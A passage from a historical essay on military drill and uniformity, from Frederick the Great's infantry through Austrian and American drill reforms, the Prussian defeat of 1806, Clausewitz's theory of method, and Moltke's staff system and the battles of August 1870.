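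Those four muskets would hardly ever have missed Winterfeldt's screen. The worst of them put all its test shots inside a rectangle about 1.2 metres high and 1.1 metres wide, and the screen was some nine metres each way. More than half of the grenadiers' shots missed it at 150 paces, so the men must have pointed their muskets badly, perhaps because they were firing fast. Burns mentions a study after Frederick's first battles which found that Prussian soldiers generally fired too low. A fault that most of the men share is a fault of training, and making them more uniform does not correct it, while drill can even spread it.

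The hit rate at Chotusitz was about a sixtieth of the 46% in Winterfeldt's trial. As a rough guess, distance could explain a factor of four, because the grenadiers' score dropped by that much between 150 and 300 paces. The height of the screen could explain up to another factor of five, since a line of men is less than six feet high and shots that hit the upper part of the screen would have passed over their heads. That leaves a factor of about three for everything else, including smoke, folds in the ground, shots at an enemy who had already moved, and fear. This remainder could be larger, since nobody knows the usual range at Chotusitz, the shots may have clustered low on the screen, and excluding casualties from swords and cannon would widen the gap.

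Differences between individual soldiers can account for no more than the remainder, and probably account for little of it. The grenadiers in the trial also differed from one another, so the 46% already reflects any effect this had on accuracy. Battle may have brought out further differences, such as those between steady and terrified men, that a quiet day at the range would not reveal. Burns notes that none of the trials reproduced the stress of combat, and concludes that an army could hope only to shoot somewhat better than its opponent.

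### The clockwork soldier

For a long time historians described Frederick's infantryman as a kind of automaton. Burns summarizes this older view in a passage that Rocky Mountain Navy reprints. In his account, fear held the army together, and generals arranged everything to stop frightened men from deserting. Troops fought in close lines on open ground, kept away from woods and hills, and moved slowly, "as a unitary organism". Frederick's remark that a soldier must fear his own officer more than the enemy seemed to confirm this view.

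Burns points out that this picture of the "clockwork soldier" rests mostly on drill manuals, regulations and military treatises, which set out what soldiers were supposed to do. Historians who read diaries, letters and daily orders find men who adapted their clothing and tactics to the conditions they met. He prefers the second kind of evidence but thinks both pictures are partly true, since the same man could behave like clockwork at a review and quite differently on campaign.

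The manuals support the older view less well than its defenders assumed. Under the 1750 regulations, a recruit was kept off guard duty for six weeks, and his instructors were to teach him kindly, without insults or blows, so that he would not become "grumpy and timid". Querengässer quotes this alongside a 1706 instruction by the Saxon general Flemming, who thought beating men on the parade ground only made them more stupid and confused. Querengässer reads Frederick's remark about fear as applying to one moment in battle, when a single man who turned to run might make the whole line run. Before the battle of Kesselsdorf in 1745, a Saxon cavalry colonel promised his men twelve ducats of his own money for every trophy and ordered the file closers to put a sword through anyone who looked for a way to escape.

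Regulations can, however, be evidence that what they forbid was happening. Flemming complained that soldiers were getting beaten almost daily, and an order against it suggests that it was hard to stop. A Saxon instruction of 1739 told officers to stay behind their own platoons and not wander off to chat, "as is usually done". A drill book's description of a perfectly attentive line doesn't show that one existed, and complaints like this are decent evidence that the line was often inattentive.

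Ilya Berkovich's *Motivation in War* (2017) argues that soldiers of the period fought more for positive reasons than from fear. Querengässer agrees that positive motives mattered more but insists, with Kesselsdorf in mind, that officers used both those motives and fear. The main work on the Prussians is *Prussian Army Soldiers and the Seven Years' War* by Katrin and Sascha Möbius, who read the letters of common soldiers. According to Storring's *Review of Prussian Army Soldiers and the Seven Years' War* (2021), they conclude that the threat of force helped keep men in formation, though officers rarely carried it out, and that honour, religious faith and encouragement from officers mattered much more. Burns, in Kabinettskriege's *Book Review* (2019), calls their case against the "machine-soldiers" of legend persuasive.

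Local ties were part of this sense of honour. Under the canton system, each Prussian regiment drew its conscripts from its own district, so a man often served beside people from his village, who would write home about it if he ran away. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Entire Army Says Hello*, Burns (2021) finds that Britain likewise built its army on religious country people from close village communities, and he thinks British and Prussian soldiers' experiences were broadly similar. In his book he describes "negotiated authority", in which officers had to earn their men's cooperation, for example by being visibly brave. Burns (2025) argues in a lecture, *The Realities of Infantry in Battle During the American Revolution*, that ordinary infantrymen brought about changes in tactics from below.

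In a well-known story, Frederick urges his tired troops to attack again with the words, "Dogs, do you want to live forever?" The soldiers answer that they have done enough for the day's pay. Hohrath treats the story as an anecdote but finds it true to life, because professional soldiers did limit what their commanders could ask of them.

Letters also have weaknesses as evidence. They come from men who were alive and willing to write, and who usually had a family waiting for news. The Möbiuses noticed that conscripts hardly mentioned comrades from outside their own villages, and inferred that small-group loyalty did not hold this army together. Storring disagrees. The letters were for people at home, who would naturally want to hear about the neighbours' sons. A soldier was also unlikely to tell his wife that he advanced because a sergeant stood behind him with a sword. Officers' memoirs are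 even less candid. Querengässer quotes a Russian officer, Andrei Bolotov, who wrote that he drilled his company with kindness and that it learned cheerfully, while some of the other company commanders did nothing but beat their men. Querengässer remarks that a great many officers told this story about themselves.

The letters disprove the claim that fear alone kept Prussian soldiers in the line, but they are much less useful for estimating how many men fought mainly from honour, or faith, or because they could see no way out. Hohrath argues that all such testimony gives plausible impressions but cannot represent the silent majority. The letters of conscripts are also poor evidence about foreign recruits like Bräker, who had no fellow villagers in the regiment to feel ashamed in front of.

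### Desertion and the loss of trained men

Bräker deserted during the battle of Lobositz. Once out of sight of his regiment, he joined a group of other deserters, and he eventually got home to Switzerland. Frederick worried constantly about such men, and he opened his instructions to his generals with a list of precautions against desertion, including not camping near large woods and visiting the tents often. These precautions are the best evidence for the older view, because they show that fear of desertion did influence how the army marched and camped.

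Hohrath doubts that desertion was unusually common, apart from certain situations in war. He thinks it mattered so much because soldiers were expensive to recruit, clothe and train, and hard to replace. For the same reason, the army seldom inflicted its savage punishments on more than a few unlucky men. When too many had deserted, the king issued a general pardon, and regiments quietly took men back. Whole units did sometimes desert, usually when food or pay failed to arrive or when commanders made demands the men thought unjustified.

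Harsh training also contributed to desertion. Soldiers of the time sang that gentlemen should not be surprised at deserters, since "we're being beaten like dogs". Bolotov claimed that the harsh company commanders in his regiment drove many of their men to run away or injure themselves. Both sources had an interest in blaming the officers, but Querengässer finds that officers themselves looked for causes beyond bad character when desertion became widespread in a regiment. Such desertion is evidence against the idea that fear produced discipline, because the beatings meant to make men uniform also drove men away.

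The Seven Years' War then removed most of the men trained in peacetime drill. Hohrath writes that by 1759 at the latest, the army bore little resemblance to the one that marched out in 1756. Long-serving soldiers were dead, the enemy occupied some of the recruiting districts, and regiments lost the regional unity that many considered a foundation of their strength. Frederick filled the gaps with shorter conscripts, men seized in occupied territory, and prisoners of war. Hohrath nevertheless judges that the armies of the later war years were no less effective or flexible than those that began the war.

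If he is right, the regiment and its routines could turn very different people into usable infantry, as the drill's designers had hoped. But Prussia's enemies were also losing their trained men, so the Prussian infantry could hold its own without meeting the standard of 1756. It is also hard to tell how much was due to the drill book and how much to the surviving officers and sergeants, from whom the new men learned how the regiment did things.

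## Copying the Prussian model, and its defeat in 1806

Frederick's victories helped persuade other governments that an army needed one set of drill regulations and the means to enforce it. Austria, which had lost to him repeatedly, issued such a set in 1749. A former Prussian captain introduced one in the American Continental Army in 1778 and 1779. Both armies seem to have benefited. Prussia kept Frederick's methods for twenty years after his death in 1786. On 14 October 1806, the French beat it so badly in two battles that its army collapsed within weeks.

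### Austria's Reglement of 1749

When Maria Theresa inherited the Austrian lands in 1740, her infantry had no common drill. Most regiments used their own manuals, usually handwritten, and she later complained that the regiments interpreted the same commands differently. Balisch, in *The Emergence of the First General Drill Reglement in 1749*, finds that the manuals differed mainly on how fast to fire and how to change formation, which neighbours in a line of battle most need to do alike. A general named Regal wrote a manual for his own regiment between 1708 and 1713, and complained that the army had as many different commands as it had generals. His regiment was to follow his manual strictly unless a commanding general ordered something else, and to return to it as soon as that general left.

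The Austrian war council had been trying to fix this since 1714. A draft for the whole infantry existed by about 1717, and Prince Eugene of Savoy, the army's leading commander, approved of it. But the aged field marshal Guido von Starhemberg replied that he had written regulations for his regiment many years before and did not intend to change them, and Eugene dropped the matter to avoid a quarrel. A version was finally issued in 1737 but was largely not put into practice. Eugene had won his battles without general regulations, but against enemies who also had none, whereas the Prussians had them. At Mollwitz an Austrian officer watched his army's recruits hide behind one another until the battalions stood thirty to forty deep, with gaps between them wide enough for whole regiments of cavalry.

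After Austria had lost all four of its major battles against Frederick in the 1740s, a military commission met in Vienna to reform the army. At one session a lieutenant and two sergeants performed one Austrian regiment's drill, the Prussian drill, and a draft by General Leopold von Daun for comparison. A revised version of Daun's draft went to every infantry regiment in June 1749. Its copper engravings of the movements helped in an army whose soldiers spoke many languages. Annual training camps followed, and Daun and other generals toured the regiments to see whether they were using the manual. Discipline took longer to improve. In one of the first mock battles, Hungarian soldiers loaded their muskets with uniform buttons and the Austrians fired back their ramrods, killing several men and wounding nearly a hundred.

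Balisch disputes the view of older historians, including those of the German General Staff, that the new regulations imitated Prussia's. The commission worked from the Austrian text of 1737, and its minutes record no wish to copy anyone. It kept the infantry four ranks deep in battle, though the Prussians had gone down to three, and kept the pointed stakes against cavalry that the Prussians had given up. Balisch makes a good case about the text, but he allows that the Austrians wanted to match Prussian efficiency by imposing a single book that every colonel had to obey.

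The Austrian drill was in some ways worse than the Prussian drill, with a confusing number of firing methods and long-winded instructions. Even so, Balisch finds that references to Austrian inferiority in drill stop after 1749, and the Austrians won several major battles against Frederick in the Seven Years' War. If the book helped, it was probably because everyone used it, not because it was especially good. How much it helped is uncertain, since Maria Theresa was also reforming taxation, recruiting and the education of officers, and the Prussian infantry was losing its trained men.

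### Steuben's simplified drill

The Continental Army had the same problem as the Austrians. According to Friedrich Wilhelm von Steuben, who reached its camp at Valley Forge in February 1778, each colonel trained his regiment "according to his own ideas, or those of any military author" he had come across. Schellhammer (2013), in *The Impact of General von Steuben*, explains how these differences could disrupt a battle plan. For a brigade of four regiments to go from column into line, each regiment's eight platoons had to wheel twice in the right order, a total of 64 movements. At Germantown, in October 1777, George Washington sent 11,000 men in four columns to converge on a British camp by night. Some units lost their way, gaps opened in the line, and brigades ran into one another and exchanged fire. Different drill was only part of the trouble. Dense fog also hid the regiments from one another,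 and uniform drill would not have prevented that.

Steuben had come with false credentials as a lieutenant general, but he knew how to train soldiers. The U.S. Army's official history describes a drill that mixed Prussian, British and American practice. Steuben simplified the British handling of the musket and slowed it down so that the men could do it properly. He had them march four abreast instead of in single file, which made a column about a quarter as long and let it form a line much sooner. He also raised the pace from 60 steps a minute to 75, the Prussian norm. At two feet a step, a regiment could now cross 300 yards in six minutes instead of seven and a half. On 19 March he began teaching a model company, whose members then helped teach everyone else at Valley Forge over six weeks. Washington banned all other drill in the meantime.

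Steuben told Benjamin Franklin that the Americans' attachment to British ways had forced him to accept many things against his principles. He also learned to explain to the men why they were doing a movement. Schellhammer thinks this suited soldiers who followed their leaders out of respect.

Congress approved the printed regulations, known as the Blue Book, on 29 March 1779. Steuben and Daun both improved on the Prussian practice of forming firing platoons from men of different companies. Daun divided each battalion into four parts to match its four companies, and Steuben had a regiment fight in eight companies, each under its own officers. The Blue Book also made regiments more alike in size. A regiment with fewer than 160 men in the ranks had to join another small one or stay out of the line of battle. Steuben wanted to keep the book secret, but Washington overruled him, hoping the militia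 would adopt the drill too, so that replacements would know it before they arrived.

The evidence on how much Steuben's work helped in battle is thinner than his fame suggests. On 20 May 1778 the Marquis de Lafayette and about 2,000 men escaped a British force of about 10,000 sent to trap them near Philadelphia. Schellhammer argues that the army could not have managed the necessary manoeuvres a few months earlier. At Monmouth, on 28 June, the Continentals fought British regulars in the open to an indecisive result. Corral, in *The Continental Army at Valley Forge, 1777 to 1778*, concludes that the winter's changes contributed directly to their performance, but those changes included organization, equipment and leadership as well as training. Some of the soldiers had also not completed the training. Journal of the American Revolution's *The Monmouth Campaign by the Numbers* (2025) shows that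 the New Jersey brigade left Valley Forge in May and took in 573 nine-month recruits between 1 May and 15 June. The army had already won at Trenton and Princeton before Steuben arrived.

There is better evidence that common drill helped Washington plan. Steuben's inspectors checked that every brigade was following the drill book. Daun had asked Maria Theresa for the same arrangement but did not get it. When the British moved up the Hudson in May 1779, Washington sent the Pennsylvania division first, because it had just passed inspection and he knew what it could do.

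### The oblique order

According to the U.S. Army's history, most of Prussia's imitators copied only the outward forms of its army. By 1806 Prussia's own generals were arguably doing something similar, since they were still using the attack that had won at Leuthen.

In the oblique order, an army attacks with one wing and holds the other back. If twenty battalions advance at the fifty-pace intervals used at Leuthen, the last is 950 paces behind the first and, at 75 paces a minute, would reach the enemy almost thirteen minutes later. Until then it is in little danger from muskets, but the enemy troops opposite cannot safely leave to help their comrades, because it may still attack them. Meanwhile, the leading battalions attack one end of the enemy's line, where they outnumber the men who can shoot back. If the attack succeeds, they roll up the line from the side, and if it fails, the half of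 the army that is still fresh can cover the retreat.

The attack depended on an enemy who stood in one long line and could not turn it quickly, and on reaching the end of that line before he noticed. Frederick reached it unnoticed at Leuthen but not at Kolin. By 1806 Napoleon had divided his army into corps, each with its own infantry, cavalry and artillery, which could march by separate roads and fight alone until others arrived. Many skirmishers fought from cover, with columns and reserves behind them. This army had no single line to roll up, and it could quickly move troops to a threatened flank. A staggered advance against it was likely to bring the battalions under fire a few at a time.

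### Jena and Auerstedt

Prussia went to war without waiting for its Russian allies. Blumberg, on the Warfare History Network website, writes that Prussia's top generals bickered for a month before agreeing on how to organize their forces. They settled on three field armies, the largest under the 71-year-old Duke of Brunswick. On 10 October the French marshal Jean Lannes destroyed a Prussian advance force at Saalfeld, and its commander, Prince Louis Ferdinand, died in the fighting.

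Four days later Napoleon met Prince Hohenlohe's army on the plateau above Jena. In the morning fog the French pushed General Tauentzien's advance guard off a height called the Dornberg, despite his counterattacks. Hohenlohe then brought up his main body, and General Grawert's infantry advanced in good order to the village of Vierzehnheiligen. It stopped there to wait for reinforcements and stood in the open for about two hours, taking heavy losses from French artillery and from skirmishers behind walls and hedges. In the early afternoon the French attacked all along the front and the Prussian line broke. General Rüchel arrived only after this, with 15,000 more men. He formed them up near Kapellendorf and sent them uphill into the advancing French, who soon routed them as well.

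At Jena, Napoleon beat the flank guard of the main Prussian army, which he mistook for the main army itself, according to History of War's *Battle of Jena, 14 October 1806*. Brunswick's larger force was farther north, near Auerstedt, where it had run into a single French corps under Marshal Louis-Nicolas Davout. The Prussian divisions there entered the battle one after another, and a large reserve hardly fought. Early in the battle a musket ball blinded and mortally wounded Brunswick, and King Frederick William III, who was present, did not clearly appoint a replacement.

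| | Jena | Auerstedt |
|---|---|---|
| French troops | 96,000, of whom about 40,000 fought | 26,000 |
| Prussian and Saxon troops | 55,000, of whom about 46,000 fought | 64,000 |
| French losses | 5,000–6,000 | about 7,000 |
| Prussian and Saxon losses, with prisoners | 26,000–27,000 | 13,000–15,000 |

Two weeks later, at Prenzlau, Hohenlohe surrendered 10,000 men.

### Clausewitz's charge and its rivals

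Clausewitz, who served in the campaign, blamed four generals by name in *On War*: Prince Louis at Saalfeld, Tauentzien on the Dornberg, Grawert, and Rüchel at Kapellendorf. He wrote that they had all thrown themselves into "the open jaws of destruction" in Frederick's oblique order, and had together ruined Hohenlohe's army as no army had ever been ruined on a battlefield. He called their method outdated and "the most downright stupidity to which methodicism ever led".

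This explanation does not account for the whole disaster. All four men fought at Saalfeld or Jena, and none at Auerstedt, where the Prussians outnumbered the French by more than two to one and still lost. Much of the damage at Vierzehnheiligen happened while Grawert's men stood waiting for Rüchel, who was late. Clausewitz was also a pupil of Scharnhorst, who wanted to reform the army, and the reformers had reason to blame its old methods. He placed the blame more broadly in his history of the campaign, writing that Prussia "was wrecked by its institutions" (quoted in Clausewitz Studies).

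Divided command explains a good deal of the defeat, especially at Auerstedt. During this campaign Clausewitz wrote his letter about Scharnhorst and the friction among senior officers. In *Jena und Prenzlau*, Hohenlohe-Schillingsfürst traces the bad feeling between Brunswick and Hohenlohe to the 1790s, when Hohenlohe had urged Brunswick to seize the passes of the Argonne before the French reached them. He thinks Brunswick's jealousy had disastrous effects in 1806. His article defends Hohenlohe, a member of his own princely house, so he may be too hard on Brunswick, but other accounts also describe quarrelling among the senior commanders.

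He also quotes two generals of the later German army who studied the defeat. Colmar von der Goltz blamed rigid tactics and subordinate commanders who could not act independently. Alfred von Schlieffen thought that Frederick's heirs had easily reproduced his army, but that they lacked Frederick himself and faced Napoleon instead of the mediocre generals Frederick had beaten.

Schlieffen may have overrated the army. Liepman (1989), in *The Prussian Reform Movement*, finds that nearly half of its soldiers were foreign mercenaries by 1804, that the army had cut recruits' training to ten weeks, and that most men in a typical regiment were on leave. The infantry that lost in 1806 was therefore probably less thoroughly drilled than Frederick's.

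The French had advantages unrelated to Prussian habits. Their officers had years of recent war experience, and at Jena they could bring up far more men. Davout reported before the battle that each of his soldiers had a pair of shoes on his feet and two more in his pack, which HistoryNet considers little short of a miracle for a corps of over 20,000. The corps system mattered most at Auerstedt, because it gave Davout's infantry its own guns and cavalry, so it could hold out without Napoleon.

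Prussia would probably have lost because of numbers, command and organization even if its generals had attacked differently. But Clausewitz's accusation explains why commanders in different places and situations chose the same kind of attack, which the other explanations do not. Ignorance is a poor explanation for Rüchel's choice. He was president of a Military Society in Berlin where, according to Liepman, Scharnhorst proposed separate divisions, deployment in depth and the use of sharpshooters along with the line in the years before the war.

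### Clausewitz's theory of method

In the same chapter of *On War*, the fourth of Book II, Clausewitz tries to say when it is right to act by habit. He first distinguishes the kinds of guidance a soldier can have. A principle, such as not sending cavalry against unbroken infantry, leaves the soldier free to judge when to make an exception. With a rule, the soldier infers what to do from a visible sign. For example, if the enemy begin to hitch up their guns during a fight, they are probably about to withdraw, so the soldier should attack harder. Regulations settle the many small matters, like formations and drill. A method is a procedure chosen from several possible ones to be used every time.

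By methodism, Clausewitz means acting by set methods instead of judging each case afresh. Cases are never quite alike, so a method has to fit the most probable ones. It aims at what he calls "an average truth". With constant use, applying the method becomes almost mechanical, and people eventually do the right thing nearly without thinking.

He thinks armies cannot do without this. Commanders rarely know all the circumstances, and even when they do, they seldom have time to plan around them. An army also has more officers at each lower rank, and the more it has, the less it can count on all of them having good judgement. A method supports the weaker ones and keeps them from wild ideas in a business where experience comes with heavy losses. Repetition also gives troops "readiness, precision, and firmness", which reduces the army's natural friction. This view is more favourable to drill than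 his chapter on friction, where the only lubricant he names is experience of war.

Clausewitz argued that officers should rely less on method as their rank rises, and not at all at the very top. A man mowing a field does not study each stalk, and how well he cuts depends on his scythe. But a man felling a few large trees has to look at the shape and lean of every trunk. If lieutenants post a thousand pickets by a method that suits nine situations in ten, about nine hundred will be well placed and most of the mistakes will be small. If a general fights one decisive battle by the same kind of method and his case is the exception, he has no other battles to make up for the mistake. Clausewitz considered ready-made plans for whole campaigns, turned out as if by a machine, worthless.

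Officers nevertheless rely on set methods at higher ranks than they should. A general who has had no chance to study war and finds the theorists useless falls back on experience, which usually means imitating a great commander. Frederick's generals kept to the oblique order, those of the French Revolution to turning movements with long extended lines, and Napoleon's to furious attacks in mass. Napoleon's marshals were winning with their shared habit, which suited the wars they were in. But such a style grows out of particular circumstances, which can change too gradually for the people using it to notice. Clausewitz thought the cure was clear criticism, in which people keep checking whether the original reasons for a method still hold.

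### When everyone makes the same mistake

Grawert's infantry showed both the good and the bad side of uniformity in a single day. It crossed open ground in formation and then stood under fire for two hours without breaking. By the drill book's standards this was a success, since the men followed their officers' orders with very little difficulty, but holding formation under fire also made them easy to hit.

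Uniformity can reduce friction inside an army, but it can also lead everyone to make the same mistake against an enemy who has changed. Suppose four generals each have a different habit of attack, and each habit has an even chance of being wrong on a given day. If the chances are independent, all four generals will be wrong one time in sixteen. If they share one habit, all four will be wrong half the time. The average number of mistakes is two in both cases, but an army can often survive two beaten divisions when it cannot survive four. The benefit of a shared habit is that all four generals are also right half the time, and their divisions then work together more easily.

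An army with a single method also has little to compare it with. The Austrian commission of 1748 could compare three drills because Austrian regiments had never agreed on one. If every regiment attacks the same way, a defeat shows that something went wrong but not whether a different attack would have done better.

Clausewitz still favoured common methods. In October 1825, when the Prussian army was about to hold some weeks of field exercises near Berlin and Potsdam as the basis for a new field manual, he sent his views to his friend Field Marshal Gneisenau. The Strategy Bridge's *A Portrait of Carl von Clausewitz as a Senior Officer* includes the first English translation of them. He doubted that a fortnight's exercise would teach what four years of war had not. He thought the manual should contain only essentials and cover only the majority of cases, because officers stop reading a book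 full of instructions that seldom apply. It should also teach the elements of fighting, up to the handling of a brigade, and so give the army a common *Methodismus*. He wrote that this was the best thing an army could receive, if it kept pace with the development of the art of war.

More unusually, he proposed that five or six officers each draft the manual on their own. They would include a couple of good drill instructors from the infantry and cavalry, a couple of soldiers with front-line experience, and a couple of men with an academic education. He expected the drafts to be very different and each to be biased, which he wanted because together they would bring out all the difficulties. Only then should a committee meet and choose from them. He thought that if the work began with a committee, everyone would hold back and agreement would be "sought too early".

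The minutes of the Austrian commission partly support him. Its members worked from one man's draft and an old set of regulations, and settled on four ranks with hardly any discussion. Daun's only remark on that part of the text was that the men should always wear clean gaiters in formation.

Clausewitz wanted a procedure that would let officers disagree while choosing a method but have everyone use the same one afterwards. He called it wishful thinking because it would be so hard to carry out. According to The Strategy Bridge, he had sat on the committee for the 1812 infantry drill manual, which the army wrote to catch up with Napoleon. The manual remained in use, with some changes, until 1843.

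## Common doctrine in place of common movements, 1815 to 1940

For half a century after Waterloo, European infantry still fought shoulder to shoulder. This made sense while muskets loaded at the muzzle, because a man had to stand to pour powder down the long barrel, and in close formation an officer could see him. In 1841 Prussia adopted the Dreyse needle gun, a rifle that loaded at the breech, the end nearest the firer, so a soldier could reload it kneeling or lying down. According to *Infantry Doctrine-2*, a history of German infantry tactics before 1914, the army kept the rifle so secret that only some light infantry and guard units had it in 1848 and 1849. The drill regulations of 1847 still assumed a muzzle-loader.

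At Königgrätz in Bohemia, in July 1866, Austrian soldiers stood up to load while Prussians shot at them lying down. The Austrians had trained to charge in columns with the bayonet, partly because they believed a moving target would be hard to hit, and they lost a great many men. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian General Staff, concluded in guidance of June 1869 that frontal bayonet attacks could no longer overcome rapid rifle fire. He wanted infantry to advance in thin lines of skirmishers who fired and took cover independently. By then the French had the Chassepot, a breech-loader with about twice the range of the Prussian rifle.

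Thinning a line makes it much longer. A company of 250 men in three ranks, with two feet for each man, is about 50 metres wide. In a single line with two metres between them, the same men stretch for 500 metres. A captain cannot make himself heard over that distance during a battle, and he cannot see men who are lying behind a bank. German officers distinguished between directed fire, for which an officer chose the target and the range, and marksmen's fire, which they had mostly left to specially trained light infantry. Now the whole infantry would have to fight like the light infantry, and many officers disliked the loss of control.

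### Ardant du Picq on scattered men

Charles Ardant du Picq, a French colonel who died of wounds near Metz in August 1870, tried to work out what would keep such men fighting. His *Battle Studies*, published in full after his death, starts from the claim that soldiers go into battle to win and do all they can to avoid the fighting. He thought discipline sets a fear of punishment or disgrace against the fear of death, but that sooner or later the fear of death is stronger.

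In ancient battles, he argues, that moment came later because the men fought close together in the open, where leaders and comrades could see anyone who weakened. Running was also dangerous, because the victors lost few men and slaughtered the losers. Modern soldiers come under fire far from the enemy and have to advance a long way through it. A brave companion can no longer shield a man from a bullet as he could from a sword. The men spread out or lose one another in broken ground, and a considerable number hide. Running away is also easier and less dangerous than it used to be.

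Ardant du Picq concludes from this that modern combat needs more cohesion than ancient combat did but gives officers less power to enforce it. If officers cannot watch the men, discipline in battle depends on "the mutual supervision of groups of men who know each other well". He argues that armies should keep these groups as stable as possible, so that men who train together in peace also fight together, because "unity and confidence cannot be improvised". A man among strangers wonders whether he can count on them, and a moment of such doubt is enough to stop an attack.

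He asked for an iron discipline that let no one escape the fight, but thought that severe laws could not produce it unless the men knew one another. Faszcza's study of his psychology of combat slightly understates this demand for discipline, presenting him as an opponent of strict discipline who wanted cohesion and initiative instead. He also considered the drill book very good for moving troops to the battlefield in good order, but no help with what they did once the fighting began.

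Ardant du Picq's theory implies a limit to how interchangeable soldiers can be. A drilled stranger could fill a gap in Frederick's line because the men on either side and the sergeant behind kept him in place. In a scattered line nobody is near enough to do that, so it matters whether his comrades know him. Ardant du Picq had little evidence for this. He took his ancient examples from historians like Livy, whose casualty figures are hard to believe, and complained that hardly any accounts of modern battles described what individual soldiers did. His book still became required reading at French, British and American military academies.

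### Moltke's problems

Ardant du Picq was thinking mainly of the men in the firing line and the officers closest to them. Moltke, who took over the General Staff in 1857, had the same difficulty with generals. Railways let states assemble armies so large that no commander could see most of his own troops, and orders could take half a day to reach them. *The Case of the Prussian General Staff*, a text for students of organizations, describes his response. Each year 120 young officers entered the war academy after a competitive examination, about 40 finished the course, and Moltke took the best 12 for the General Staff. They worked under him and rode with him on manoeuvres, then alternated between his staff and regimental duty. The text calls them "duplicates" of the supreme commander and quotes the historian Michael Howard, who explained that they were meant to "react to unexpected situations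 as he would wish".

The training consisted largely of problems on a map. In *Moltke's Tactical Problems from 1858 to 1882*, Moltke describes a situation in half a page, including the strength of each side, the state of the ground and the hours of daylight left, and asks the officer what he would do. In one problem of 1858, an eastern corps is marching on the Oder to stop an enemy from crossing. At four in the afternoon, the commander of its leading division learns that the enemy has already entrenched the hills on the near bank and that more troops are pouring over the bridge at Frankfurt. In the next problem, the officer switches sides and writes the western corps's orders for the following morning. He then returns to the eastern side, where the division is now retreating with an enemy on its flank and the corps commander, who has just read the report, must decide whether to support it.

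Moltke added a note on how to write the western order. The order had to show clearly what the commanding general intended, but leave out anything the subordinate commanders could arrange themselves. Officers who had written many such orders would know, when they received one, what the general had left unsaid, and could guess what a neighbour with the same order would probably do.

The General Staff published the collection after Moltke's death and wrote in the preface that some of the problems now left officers little room to reach different decisions. This suggests that the training had made them think alike, though the problems may just have been easy.

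Moltke trained few officers in this way, but he placed them in influential posts. Every army corps had one as the general's chief assistant, who drafted his orders and could issue urgent ones in his absence. Generals ranged from brilliant to mediocre, but their chief assistants had all trained at the same school. Divisions were alike too, down to the number of spoons and cooking pots, so a general could move from one to another without learning new arrangements.

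### August 1870

Written procedure worked well at the start of the war with France. The staff had already worked out the departure time, journey, meal stops and destination of every body of troops, so the king only had to sign the order. He signed it on 16 July 1870, and two weeks later 300,000 men had assembled on and beyond the Rhine. Moltke had planned nothing in similar detail beyond the advance to the frontier, because he thought the first serious clash with the enemy would change everything. He wanted the three German armies to stay close together and attack the French with superior numbers wherever they found them.

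On 6 August his subordinates fought two battles that neither he nor the army commanders had intended.

The Crown Prince of Prussia, who led the Third Army in Alsace, planned to concentrate and rest his troops that day. At seven in the morning one of his brigades crossed the stream in front of the town of Wörth, because its commander thought it sensible to hold a crossing. The brigade ran into a large French force on the slopes beyond and broke off after half an hour. A Bavarian corps to the north had orders to send a division against the French flank if it heard artillery near Wörth, so it advanced when it heard the guns. To the south another corps was already fighting. General von Kirchbach, whose V Corps stood in the centre, heard gunfire on both sides and attacked, so that the French could not turn all their strength against one of his neighbours.

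The Crown Prince then ordered that nobody should bring on a battle. Kirchbach decided he could no longer withdraw without harm, and kept fighting on his own responsibility. The Bavarians obeyed and pulled back, just when an attack from their side would have helped him most. They were recent allies with an army of their own, and may have been less used to the Prussian way of treating orders. But Kirchbach was also more heavily engaged than they were when the order arrived, so doctrine may not explain the difference.

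The corps to the south kept attacking, the Bavarians eventually returned, and troops from Württemberg joined in. By five o'clock the French were fleeing, leaving more than 9,000 prisoners. The Germans won but lost over 10,000 men. Headquarters had not planned a battle, so the cavalry division that should have pursued the French was still in its quarters and did not arrive until nine in the evening.

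About forty miles to the north-west, General von Kameke reached Saarbrücken around noon with the leading troops of his division. A whole French corps under General Frossard held the heights of Spicheren, a steep and partly wooded position south of the town. Kameke mistook the corps for the rearguard of a retreating army and attacked with the one brigade he had.

Three other Prussian generals ordered their troops to Saarbrücken without waiting to find out whether Kameke had been right, and two subordinate commanders set off towards the sound of the guns before any order reached them. The first reinforcements arrived at about four o'clock, when one of Kameke's wings had been driven back and the other was in trouble. By nightfall the French were withdrawing, although they had outnumbered the Germans on the field all day. The Prussians lost 4,871 men and the French 4,078.

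The reinforcements arrived in whatever order the roads allowed, and their battalions became so mixed with those already fighting that hardly anyone could control them. Three commanding generals arrived and took charge in turn. One division stopped for the night a few miles away because the woods muffled the guns and its commander thought the fight was over. So many troops were near Saarbrücken only because the First Army had strayed into the Second Army's path, against Moltke's intentions.

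Kameke got into trouble at Spicheren by following the habit of attacking at once and marching to the guns, and other generals rescued him because they shared it. If he had been the only one with that habit, the French would probably have destroyed his brigade, although there would have been no battle that day if no general had had it. His colleagues could rely on one another to come, even if they disagreed with his judgement or did not know what it was.

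The Prussian victory depended heavily on how the French behaved. Frossard had three other corps nine to nineteen miles away. Of the divisions behind him, three received orders to help, and two of those arrived after the fighting was over. Had French generals behaved like Prussian ones, Kameke might have faced several more divisions by mid-afternoon. Moltke later defended the battle by arguing that a victory nearly always fits into a strategy, but he had little reason to criticize subordinates who had just won, even though they had not asked him first.

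*The Case of the Prussian General Staff* credits the German victory in the war to staff officers and standard divisions, but it wrongly describes the French as equal in numbers. The three German armies began with 384,000 men, while the French had perhaps 250,000 ready. *Infantry Doctrine-2* attributes more of the victory to this advantage and to the Germans' willingness to accept very high losses. Shared training made it easier to bring the larger numbers together, but those numbers also let the Germans survive mistakes that would have ruined a smaller army.

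### Mission command and its critics

Independence worked less well below the rank of general. Nelsen (1987), in *Auftragstaktik*, writes that in 1866 and 1870 captains and lieutenants often had to make decisions once reserved for senior commanders, without being trained for it, and that the results were "frequently disastrous". The army responded in the infantry drill regulations of 1888, under which commanders were to give subordinates general directions about what to do and let them decide how. This is mission command, often called *Auftragstaktik*. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Auftragstaktik Mission Command* finds the term, alongside several variants, in military publications of the 1890s, although Nelsen believes that German generals invented it after the Second World War.

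As Nelsen describes the mature system, a commander tells each subordinate his task, his resources and any limits on what he may do. He also explains his intent, the result he wants from the whole operation. If the situation changes, the subordinate can alter or even abandon his task, as long as he still serves the intent and answers for his decision afterwards. An officer who makes an honest mistake has done less wrong than one who waits for orders. The commander stays well forward and steps in when a subordinate is doing something plainly unsound.

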